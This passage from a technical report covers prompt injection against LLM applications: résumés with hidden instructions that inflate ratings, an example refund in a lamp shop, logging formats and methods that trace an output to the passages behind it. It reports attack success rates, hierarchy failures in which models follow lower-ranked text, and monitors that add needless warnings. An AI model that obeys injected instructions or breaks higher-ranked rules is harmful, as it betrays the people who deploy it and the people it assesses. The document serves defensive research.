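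The next table shows the share of attacks that succeeded for each placement. Each percentage comes from 50 tests (five models and ten texts). In some tests, the model also had to report whether the résumé contained an injection.

| Warning to the model | Must report injections | In system message | In user message | In tool message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| None | Yes | 54% | 34% | 34% |
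| In the system message | No | 16% | 20% | 22% |
| In the system message | Yes | 18% | 16% | 12% |
| Next to the résumé | No | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| Next to the résumé | Yes | 18% | 4% | 12% |

Without a warning or a duty to report injections, moving the résumé from the system message, where it had the developer's authority, to a tool message, where it should have had none, gave the models practically no protection. Warnings helped far more. Those in the table consisted of a statement that the applicant was trying to manipulate the model, along with tags around the untrusted text.

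The lowest rates came from putting the warning beside the résumé in a user message, but the advantage over the other placements is uncertain. A rate of 4% is two successes in 50 tests and 12% is six, so few that chance could account for the gap.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. Averaged over all the prompts, attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on o4-mini, 9.6% on GPT-4.1 and 52.1% on GPT-4.1 mini. With the best prompt, none of the ten texts succeeded on GPT-4.1 mini, but a new text still could. An attack that raised only a few ratings would also count as a failure, though one changed rating could matter to an employer choosing between two applicants.

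### What OWASP advises

In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks for applications that use language models, and prompt injection came first again. For this edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and could classify 6,639 of them. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one-quarter to the incidents. Ranked by incidents alone, prompt injection would have been outside the top ten.

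Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to companies' efforts to stop these attacks. That may be right, but practitioners could also be overestimating the danger, or victims could be failing to notice attacks. Public databases can't show which explanation is correct. They also can't show which prompt format is safer unless they record the format used, and that information is missing even for the much-studied EchoLeak case.

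Regardless of the count, OWASP's main advice is that developers should assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and should restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. Invicti quotes the new edition as telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The National Cyber Security Centre similarly argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

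According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the list also advises that system messages, tool descriptions and other hidden context shouldn't contain passwords or be the only control on who may do what. A refund rule in a system message only instructs the model, so the shop still needs something else to enforce it.

### Limiting permissions outside the model

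OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its LLM Top 10. Excessive agency is the risk that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. The remedy is mostly ordinary software, and Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) describes the recommended design, in which trusted code holds the credentials, each operation gets only the permissions it needs, and a program with fixed rules checks every sensitive request just before carrying it out.

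The lamp shop's order tool could take the customer's identity from the login instead of the model, so that no wording in the chat could open another customer's order. The shop could also restrict the email tool to the address on the account and require an employee to approve refunds above a certain amount.

A simple bound shows why such limits are worth having even with a well-trained model:

expected loss ≤ number of attempts × success rate per attempt × largest loss from one success

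Training and a better prompt format make attacks less likely to succeed, and permission limits reduce the most that a successful attack can cost. If each of 1,000 attacks has a 1% chance of success and a shop's refund tool can pay at most $40 per attack, the expected loss is at most $400. The shop can set the payment limit itself, but it can't easily know the success rate in advance because attackers adapt.

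A check has to be independent of the error it is meant to catch. Some coding agents use a second model to approve risky actions, and that model reads the conversation to learn what the user authorised. He et al. found that wrong role labels could mislead this reviewer too, in all three tested agents that had one. A fixed rule in code that forbids the action doesn't have this weakness.

Permission limits can't prevent every kind of harm. Copilot needed permission to read the worker's files to do its job, so a defence against EchoLeak also had to control where information could go. In the résumé experiments, the harm was the inflated rating itself, which the model could produce without tools. Only a more resistant model, a better prompt or a person who checks the résumé can help there. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* recommends combining damage containment with the instruction hierarchy and the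 separation of instructions from data.

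## What logs of each format record

If the shop's refund tool has no limit of its own, a refund that the rule forbids can go through. Suppose the customer with the six-week-old lamp gets the full price back. The assistant had fetched the manufacturer's warranty page, which contains the sentence "Lamps with a faulty switch qualify for a full refund for 90 days." The manufacturer meant lamps bought from its own website, so this wasn't an attack. A month later the shop's bookkeeper notices the payment, and an engineer opens the log to work out why the refund went through.

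### One refund in two logs

The application had called the model four times. The first call contained the question about delivery. The second added the question about the return, and the model requested the warranty page. The third included that page, and the model called the refund tool. The fourth included the tool's confirmation, which the model relayed to the customer.

With concatenated prompts, the log contains strings. The engineer searches the third string for "90 days" and finds the sentence under the typed heading "Warranty page". The shop's software probably put it there, but a customer could have produced the same characters by pasting the page and its heading into the chat box. The engineer can check the manufacturer's website, but the page may have changed since.

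With role-separated prompts, the log contains lists of messages. The sentence is in a tool message, and an identifier links that message to the assistant message where the model requested the page by its address. The engineer can therefore rule out the customer as the source. The tool message also preserves the page's wording from that day.

Messages have less of an advantage in showing when the sentence entered the prompt. If the shop kept every prompt, either log shows that the sentence was in the third but not the second. If it kept only the last prompt, the string gives the sentence's position, while the list also shows that it came after the request for the page. Neither format includes clock times unless the software adds them.

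Both logs also contain the wording of the refund rule, so if the shop had just shortened its limit from 60 days to 30, the engineer could read which limit the model received. A program can compare a separate system message with every saved version of the rule. If the prompt is a single string, the program has to search it for each version, and it may find two matches if the newer version only adds a sentence to the older one.

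| Question | String from the third call | Messages from the third call | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the sentence? | Probably the manufacturer, judging by a typed heading | Whoever wrote the page at the requested address | The source, saved by the code that fetched the page |
| When did it enter? | Unknown, apart from its position | After the model requested the page | The time of each model call and tool call |
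| Which refund rule applied? | The wording, with no certain end | The wording, as a separate entry | A version number and the date it went live |

Even a complete log shows only that the sentence was in the prompt. To find out whether it led to the refund, the engineer would need to compute how much each piece of text contributed to the output.

### Common field names for model calls

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes conventions for naming the fields in logs of model calls, which make it easier to search logs from several tools together. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation, such as a model call, with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes.

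OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of attributes for generative AI, has three for the text of a model call:

- `gen_ai.system_instructions` holds instructions that the application sends separately from the chat history.
- `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the chat history in the order the application sent it. Each message has a role and one or more parts, and a tool's result has the same identifier as the request for it.
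- `gen_ai.output.messages` holds the model's replies.

The shop's refund rule belongs under system instructions if the provider's interface has a separate field for system text, and with the input messages if the rule is sent as a message in the list. An engineer who searches only the system instructions could therefore wrongly conclude that the assistant had no refund rule.

Earlier versions of the conventions specified one event per message. According to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a blog post from the database company Greptime, long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search and connect. Version 1.37 replaced them with the three combined fields, which software can attach to the span or to a single event for the whole call.

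A full record of every call takes up a lot of space because the application resends the history each time. If each of 20 calls adds one message, the log contains 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 copies of messages. The repetition is useful in an investigation because an engineer can compare successive calls to see when a sentence first appeared and whether agent software later moved it from a tool message to a user message.

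### What the default settings leave out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises that software record instructions, messages and outputs only if the developer opts in, because they are sensitive and often large. The same applies to the arguments and results of tool calls.

With the default settings, the engineer would learn that the assistant made four model calls and used a page-fetching tool, then a refund tool. The log would normally include token counts too. A jump of 2,000 input tokens between the second and third calls would suggest that the page was long, but the engineer couldn't read the page, its address or the refund rule.

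Developers who opt in can put the text on the span. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable for test systems, or for any system where the volume is manageable and the storage meets privacy rules. For busy or sensitive applications, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span. The shop could then let many employees see response times but only a few read customers' messages. The conventions don't yet specify a standard format for the reference.

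Opting in to message logging doesn't guarantee an exact copy of what the model received. Logging software may shorten or filter messages, and a developer can add code that changes them before they reach the log. If this code replaces customers' names with a placeholder, for example, an engineer can't tell from the log whether the model received the names or the placeholder, unless the code also records its changes.

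Many applications also save money by keeping only a sample of their spans. If the shop kept 5%, the refund would probably be missing. Applications commonly keep every operation that ends in an error as a precaution, but this wouldn't help here because the refund went through without a technical error. However, OpenTelemetry advises that code for storing text elsewhere should run whether or not the span is in the sample.

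### An unfinished standard

The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, when it released version 1.42.0 of its general conventions. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they have "Development" status in the new repository, which had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move.

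OpenTelemetry advises tools built on version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep their old field names by default and to switch only when the developer changes a setting. Logs from different tools may therefore use different field names for some time, and one company could easily have both kinds. Greptime nevertheless considers the core ideas settled and calls building on the conventions a reasonable bet.

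### A role is not a source

The tool role covers every website, file and database that an assistant can read. If the shop's assistant had fetched the warranty page, a customer forum and a repair guide, all three would have the tool role in the log. The engineer would have to tell them apart by the arguments of each tool call, which the default settings don't record. OpenTelemetry has attributes for the identifiers of data sources and retrieved documents, but an identifier is of little use if someone has since edited the document. The shop would need a copy of the text as the assistant received it.

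The user role can be just as misleading. Peleg Pelc and colleagues worked out how two popular open-source agents, OpenClaw and OpenCode, build their prompts. When OpenClaw starts a task on a timer, it puts the task's instructions in a user message. When OpenCode shortens a long conversation, it inserts a user message with the question of what has happened so far, followed by an assistant message with the summary. It also adds reminders to the end of the user's latest message. An investigator who took these logs literally would attribute words to a user who never typed them.

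### The message list is not the model's input

Between the logged list and the model there is still a chat template and a tokenizer:

model input = tokenize( template( messages, tool definitions, settings ) )

A change to any of these can alter the model's input without changing the logged messages. With Gemma 3, for example, the shop's log would show a separate system message, but the model would not have received the text in that form. Software that re-renders an old message list in OpenAI's harmony format may insert the current date instead of the original one.

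The refund tool's definition could also explain the payment, if it recommended using the tool for any faulty product. However, OpenTelemetry recommends against logging tool definitions by default because they can be long.

A team that runs its own model can save the version of the template and tokenizer with each call. Saving the token IDs is safer, because rendered text doesn't distinguish a real boundary marker from the same characters typed as ordinary text. At four bytes per ID, a 10,000-token prompt takes up only 40 kilobytes. The attribute list on OpenTelemetry's main site has no field for the template or the token sequence, so the team would have to add its own fields.

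Customers of hosted models can't do this. Peleg Pelc and colleagues point out that providers insert the contents of some fields, such as tool definitions, into the context themselves, and that users don't control where these go or how they look. The shop can at least record which model replied. An application may request "gpt-4o", for example, and get a reply from a particular dated version. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the name of the model requested and the name of the model that replied.

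### A string can be as traceable as messages

The refund was harder to investigate from the string because the software didn't record where each piece began and ended, although it could have. In the next table, the shop stores the third call as one string, along with the range of characters that came from each source.

| Characters | Source | Version or time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–412 | Shop's instructions, including the refund rule | Version 14 |
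| 413–505 | Customer | 14:02:10 |
| 506–560 | Assistant | 14:02:13 |
| 561–700 | Customer | 14:05:24 |
| 701–9,840 | Warranty page, with its address | Fetched at 14:05:31 |

If the sentence about 90 days begins at character 6,215, it came from the warranty page. The engineer can answer all three questions better with this record than with a list of messages labeled only by role. The table also shows who supplied the typed headings, so they no longer cause confusion.

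The ranges have to match the final string exactly. If the software escapes the surname O'Brien after it has recorded the ranges, a six-character code replaces the apostrophe and every later range is off by five. Programming languages also count some characters differently, so an emoji can be one character in Python and two in JavaScript. The software should therefore record the ranges as it joins the pieces, then check them by splitting the string at those ranges and comparing the results with the originals.

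A log that stores a prompt as a single string can still record the role of each message. OpenTelemetry's withdrawn `gen_ai.prompt` attribute held the whole prompt as one string, but the example value OpenTelemetry gives for it is a list of messages written out as text, each with a role. The current fields may also be written out this way where a system can't store structured data on spans. A program can split such a string back into messages.

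Stored ranges help the engineer, but the model still receives an unmarked string. Developers may also forget to write the extra code that stored ranges require, whereas a role-separated interface makes them declare some boundaries in every call. A list of messages is therefore the better default for tracing failures, but for either prompt format, a log that names each source is better than one that records only roles.

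### A language for describing contexts

A log records individual prompts but not the rule the software uses to build them. Developers usually describe that rule loosely in prose or leave readers to find it in the code. Peleg Pelc and colleagues had to study both the code and recorded model calls to work out the rules for OpenClaw and OpenCode. Their Agentic Context Description Language, presented at a conference in May 2026, is meant to make such rules explicit.

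A description in this language lists each message in a prompt, along with the message's role and the pieces of information it contains. Each piece has a symbol showing where it comes from.

| Kind of information | Symbol | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | A name in capitals | The refund rule |
| State that the application maintains | `sys` | Settings and the history of tool calls |
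| State of the outside world | `env` | The customer's question |
| Earlier output of the model | `resp` | The answer about delivery |
| Result of a computation | The function's name | A search for relevant documents |

The number after `@` gives the time. The customer's second question is `env.user_input[@2]`, and the prompt the shop sends after the first tool result in that turn belongs to step 2.1. Loops and conditions describe how the history grows and when certain text appears, such as a summary that the software adds only once a conversation gets too long.

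The engineer could compare the log with this description. If the description puts fetched pages in tool messages but the log shows one in a user message, the software has a fault. The description would also show that every later prompt repeats the warranty page, so the sentence could affect answers long after the refund.

Small differences in these rules can matter. When Peleg Pelc and colleagues removed the model's earlier reasoning from one test agent's history, the agent did worse on reasoning tasks and slightly better on coding tasks. This supports their case for describing contexts precisely, but the experiment didn't test whether the language helps anyone find faults.

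The language deliberately leaves out exact wording, so it can't replace a log. It is also a limited guide to provenance. In the published examples, tool results have the `sys` symbol because they belong to the history that the application maintains, so a stranger's web page would have the same symbol as the shop's own settings. Developers who want to separate trusted from untrusted text would have to name the source in more detail.

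### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require logging for high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. Software that ranks job applicants by their résumés would normally fall under Annex III. An assistant that answers questions about lamps probably belongs to neither group.

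According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make its operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They have to cover events that help with three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
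- monitoring by the provider after the system goes on the market
- monitoring by the organisations that use the system

Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, messages or roles. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

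These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

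Technical standards will supply some of the missing detail. A system that meets a standard formally recognised by the EU is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

CEN-CENELEC's planned logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was a draft open for comment in May 2026. It has sections on choosing which events to log and on storing and protecting the logs. It refers to a second, international draft, which the German engineering association VDE summarises in *EU AI Act* (2025). The international draft calls for details such as error codes, times and component identifiers, but doesn't impose a fixed layout.

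A provider of résumé-screening software could therefore probably comply by storing either messages or strings with source ranges. Logs without any text would be harder to defend, because an investigator with only times and token counts would have almost no way to discover that a hidden instruction in a résumé had raised an applicant's rating.

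## Experiments in tracing an output to its source

The lamp shop's log shows that the model had received the manufacturer's sentence about 90 days when it called the refund tool, but it doesn't show whether that sentence led to the refund. The model might have granted the refund just because the customer asked.

The engineer may want to know which passage led to the refund, where that passage came from, and why it overrode the shop's rule. A method can identify the 90-day sentence without showing who wrote it, and knowing the author doesn't explain why the model followed that sentence instead of the rule.

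### Removing text to see what changes

The simplest test is to remove a passage T and see how much less likely the output becomes. Researchers call this leave-one-out:

score(T) = p(output | whole prompt) − p(output | prompt without T)

*CausalArmor* (2026) applies leave-one-out to agents. The method triggers a defence when untrusted text influences the model's next action more than the user's request does.

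Leave-one-out fails when either of two passages could produce the output on its own. Suppose the 90-day sentence appears in both the warranty page and a repair guide, and the probability of a refund is 2% with neither, 90% with either one and 92% with both. Removing either page lowers the probability by only 2 points, so both look unimportant.

Testing each passage on its own avoids this problem but misses passages that affect the output only in combination. For example, one page might list the lamp's switch as type B, while another includes a promise of refunds for type B switches.

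Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both cases. The method adds passages one at a time in every possible order and averages the increase each one causes. In the refund example, the warranty page adds 88 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 45 points. A long context has too many orders to try, so researchers sample a few, but with 200 passages even one order takes 200 model runs.

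### How TracLLM searches a long context

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduced this work by scoring groups of passages before single ones. To find the five most influential passages out of 200, their program does the following:

1. It keeps halving the context until it has more than five groups, in this case eight groups of 25 passages.
2. It scores each group by its contribution to the output.
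3. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It halves the remaining groups and repeats steps 2 and 3 until every group is a single passage.

This takes six rounds with at most ten groups each, so one random order needs at most 58 model runs instead of 200.

A passage that works only in combination with others has an effect in some orders but not all. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of the increases for each group. It also runs the search with leave-one-out, single-passage and Shapley scores, and gives each passage its highest score.

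Wang and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage under two conditions. The program must return enough passages, and either any one of the responsible passages must be sufficient to produce the output or all of them must be necessary. Real outputs may fit neither pattern, and the experiments estimated Shapley values from only 20 orderings rather than computing them exactly.

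They also traced a well-known mistake, in which Google's AI search summary suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because of a joke on Reddit. Given 303 comments from that discussion, TracLLM identified the joke as the most influential. The test used Llama 3.1 8B instead of Google's model, so it shows which comment could explain the answer but can't confirm what happened in Google's system.

### How AttnTrace uses attention weights

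Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones. Their program gives a model the prompt together with the finished output. For each token i in the context, it computes

a(i) = average attention weight from the output's tokens to token i

The average covers every attention head in every layer of the model. Attention heads are parallel units within a layer, and each computes its own weights.

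Averaging a(i) over a whole passage gives a poor score, because attention concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the other tokens add mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest values in each passage.

Attention weights also have to sum to 1, so passages that promote the same output split the attention. AttnTrace therefore scores a random 40% of the passages, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. If five passages promote the same output, a typical sample contains only two of them.

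High attention doesn't prove that a passage caused the output, so the researchers also checked whether attacks still worked after the identified passages were removed. In one test with three planted instructions per document, attacks succeeded 77% of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest cut the success rate to 1%, and removing TracLLM's five cut it to 3%.

### Accuracy, running time and failures

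Both projects used the same six datasets. MuSiQue, NarrativeQA and QMSum contain documents averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words, and the researchers planted an instruction at five random places in each document, telling the model to give a wrong answer. For NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, they added five false texts per question to a database from which the system retrieved 50 passages. Each method had to return five passages.

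The table gives results for one dataset of each kind, using Llama-3.1-8B. Precision is the share of returned passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method returned.

| Method | MuSiQue: precision / recall | Seconds | HotpotQA: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients (sensitivity to small changes in the input) | 6% / 4% | 9 | 33% / 33% | 2 |
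| Asking the model to cite its sources | 22% / 17% | 2 | 68% / 68% | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% / 13% | 192 | 27% / 27% | 27 |
| Each passage alone | 94% / 77% | 4 | 77% / 77% | 2 |
| Shapley values, few orders | 68% / 55% | 456 | 75% / 75% | 146 |
| ContextCite (a simple model fitted to random removals) | 72% / 60% | 411 | 74% / 74% | 170 |
| Plain average attention | 77% / 63% | 2 | 75% / 75% | 1 |
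| TracLLM | 94% / 77% | 404 | 80% / 80% | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 99% / 81% | 22 | 95% / 95% | 8 |

Recall on MuSiQue couldn't reach 100% because the average document had about six malicious passages and AttnTrace returned only five. The researchers split documents every 100 words, and a planted instruction that crossed a split counted as two malicious passages. AttnTrace's recall of 81% is therefore close to the maximum.

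On MuSiQue, testing each passage alone worked as well as TracLLM and took a hundredth of the time. It worked because each planted instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself. In another test, it took two planted texts together to make GPT-4o mini give the wrong answer. Testing passages alone then found only 14% of the malicious passages, compared with 95% for TracLLM. AttnTrace found 98% in a later run of the same test. An investigator could sensibly test passages alone first, then use a slower method if removing the suspected passage doesn't change the output.

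Asking a model to cite its sources is a risky way to trace an output after an attack. On the Natural Questions (NQ) dataset, GPT-4o's citations were 88% precise, but only 50% precise when the planted texts were also written to influence the citations.

RAGOrigin, a method designed for systems that retrieve documents, matched or slightly beat AttnTrace on standard attacks in about half the time. But when an attack was split into four pieces, RAGOrigin found 37% of the pieces on MuSiQue, compared with 87% for AttnTrace.

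TracLLM and AttnTrace both return a fixed number of passages. If that number is five and only one passage is responsible, the other four are false leads. Neither method accounts for what the model learned in training. If the model would have granted the refund without the warranty page, both methods would still return five passages. TracLLM suggests checking how likely the output is with no context.

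AttnTrace uses Llama as a substitute for closed models, because outsiders can't read their attention weights. It found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers on MuSiQue. But those passages stated the wrong answer outright, and a substitute could be worse at tracing subtler influences.

### From the passage to its origin

In a long conversation, the passage closest to an output may only repeat something from earlier. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promised a full refund from the customer's travel insurance. Ordinary attention scores pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which didn't mention insurance. The promise was based on the customer's health reason and on an insurance record that the assistant had looked up much earlier.

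Tokengeist applies an existing tracing method repeatedly, and each message's role determines the next step. It first finds up to three earlier messages that best explain the output. If one is a user or system message, the trace stops there. If it is an assistant message, Tokengeist traces that message's own sources. If it is a tool result, Tokengeist goes to the assistant message that called the tool and traces the sources of that call.

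Tang and colleagues tested source tracing on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, using four small open models. On the longer conversations, a single pass with two attention-based methods found 18% of the original sources on average, and repeated tracing found 87%. Language models produced the reference answers and the researchers reviewed only a sample, so the scores partly measure agreement between models.

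AttnTrace did badly in this test. With Llama on the longer conversations, Tokengeist scored 20 out of 100 for correct links between messages when it used AttnTrace, and 53 when it used plain average attention. Evidently, a method that is good at finding planted instructions isn't necessarily good at tracing ordinary facts through a conversation.

For the lamp shop, Tokengeist might trace the refund to the warranty page, then to the assistant's request for that page and finally to the customer's question. This shows how the page entered the conversation, but the engineer would have to use the address in the log to find out who wrote it. Tokengeist also relies on role labels being correct. If the agent software had put a summary of the page in a user message, the trace would stop there and wrongly identify the customer as the source.

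### Why the model gave the passage authority

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, look for the reason in a model's written reasoning. They distinguish three failures, shown here with the refund:

- **Instruction identification:** the reasoning leaves out the 30-day rule or misstates it.
- **Conflict resolution:** the reasoning mentions both the rule and the warranty page but concludes that the page takes priority.
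- **Response realization:** the reasoning correctly concludes that the shop can't give a refund, but the model calls the refund tool anyway.

The researchers took conflicts between system and user messages from IHEval and put 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between the two messages. At each length they ran 541 conflicts over rules, such as word counts, and 1,860 conflicts over safety, such as keeping a code secret. A program checked the replies. When a reply broke the higher-ranked instruction, a language model read the reasoning and identified the first stage that had failed.

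Models generally failed more often as the system message got further away. In conflicts over rules, Qwen3.6-35B at first mostly resolved them wrongly, but it increasingly overlooked the system message's instruction as conversations got longer. Gemma-4-31B changed in the same way but failed less often.

In safety conflicts, Qwen mostly chose the wrong instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right conclusion but didn't act on it. In one safety example, the reasoning included the rule that a secret code must not appear in the reply, but the reply contained the code. Every prompt in these tests had separate roles, so missing role labels can't explain the failures.

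Kariyappa and Suh treat the written reasoning as imperfect evidence of the model's computation. The diagnosis also requires someone to know which instructions conflict and which should take priority. If a model's activations are available but its reasoning isn't, role probes might show whether the model represented the warranty page as user text.

### Repairing hierarchy failures

A model may correctly identify a conflict between the system message and the user's message when asked about it, even if it fails to follow the system message when answering. In one test, the system message told Gemma to use only English and the user asked for French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. When asked only whether the user's message conflicted with the system message, it almost always answered correctly.

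Kariyappa and Suh used this ability in two fixes that require no training. With an input monitor, a second copy of the model checks the latest message for conflicts while the first copy writes its reply. If the second copy finds a conflict, the software discards the reply, adds a warning and starts again. With an output monitor, the model reviews its own draft and rewrites it if it breaks a higher-ranked instruction.

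The output monitor reduced failures on conflicts over rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The next table gives some other results.

| Measure | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in successful adaptive attacks, Gemma | 56% | 49% |
| Reduction in successful adaptive attacks, GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |
| Increase in median response time, Gemma | 17% | 48% |
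| Needless warnings on harmless rule-following requests, Claude | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Needless warnings on harmless safety requests, Claude | 0.4% | 20.8% |

Claude gained less than the other two models against adaptive attacks. Gemma and GPT-5.3 gave needless warnings at most 2.4% of the time. On AgentDojo, where the attacks arrive in tool output, both monitors cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 3.7% to zero without making the model worse at its tasks.

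### What the prompt format contributes

Finding the passage responsible for an output doesn't require separate messages. The TracLLM and AttnTrace experiments joined the instructions, context and question with a single template and divided the context into passages without using roles.

The size of the pieces affects precision and recall. In one test on MuSiQue, AttnTrace had 91% precision and 69% recall when it scored sentences, and 57% precision and 100% recall when it scored paragraphs. Whole messages may be too large to use as pieces. The shop's warranty page is one tool message of more than 9,000 characters, and the engineer would have to divide it to find the 90-day sentence.

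Fixed cuts can also split an instruction in two. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sliding a window of ten tokens along the joined context, finding the three places with the most attention and keeping the text around each. A second model then judges whether that text contains a prompt injection. On AgentDojo, this reduced attack success against GPT-4o mini from 22% to at most 1%, and each check took 8.2 seconds. The second model did equally well on AgentDojo when it read the entire context, so tracing wasn't responsible for the improvement there, though it did help on some long documents.

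Message boundaries and roles are more useful for finding a passage's origin. Tokengeist needs a record of where each message begins and whether the model wrote it. A string would need stored source ranges to provide the same information.

Roles matter even more for diagnosing why a model treated a passage as authoritative, because the failure stages and both monitors rely on some messages outranking others. If the shop had put everything in one user message, the lack of ranking would already be part of the explanation.

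No published experiment appears to compare tracing under the two formats directly. A fair test would use the same conversations in three forms:

- separate messages
- one string with stored source ranges
- one string without them

The model would receive identical input in the two string versions, so any difference in their results would come from the information available to the tracing program. A difference in results between the separate messages and the string with ranges would come mostly from how the format changes the model's processing.

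The researchers would need to know the true cause of each output, which they could establish by planting instructions and ordinary facts in the prompt and then removing them. They should trace only outputs that are the same in all three formats, and report separately how often the format changed the output. Some messages should have misleading roles, such as a user message that contains a summary of a web page. The test should score the passage and its origin separately, because a program could find the right passage but attribute it to the wrong origin.

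Small tests would miss modest effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, researchers would need about 900 independent outputs per format, though probably fewer if they compare the same conversations across formats.
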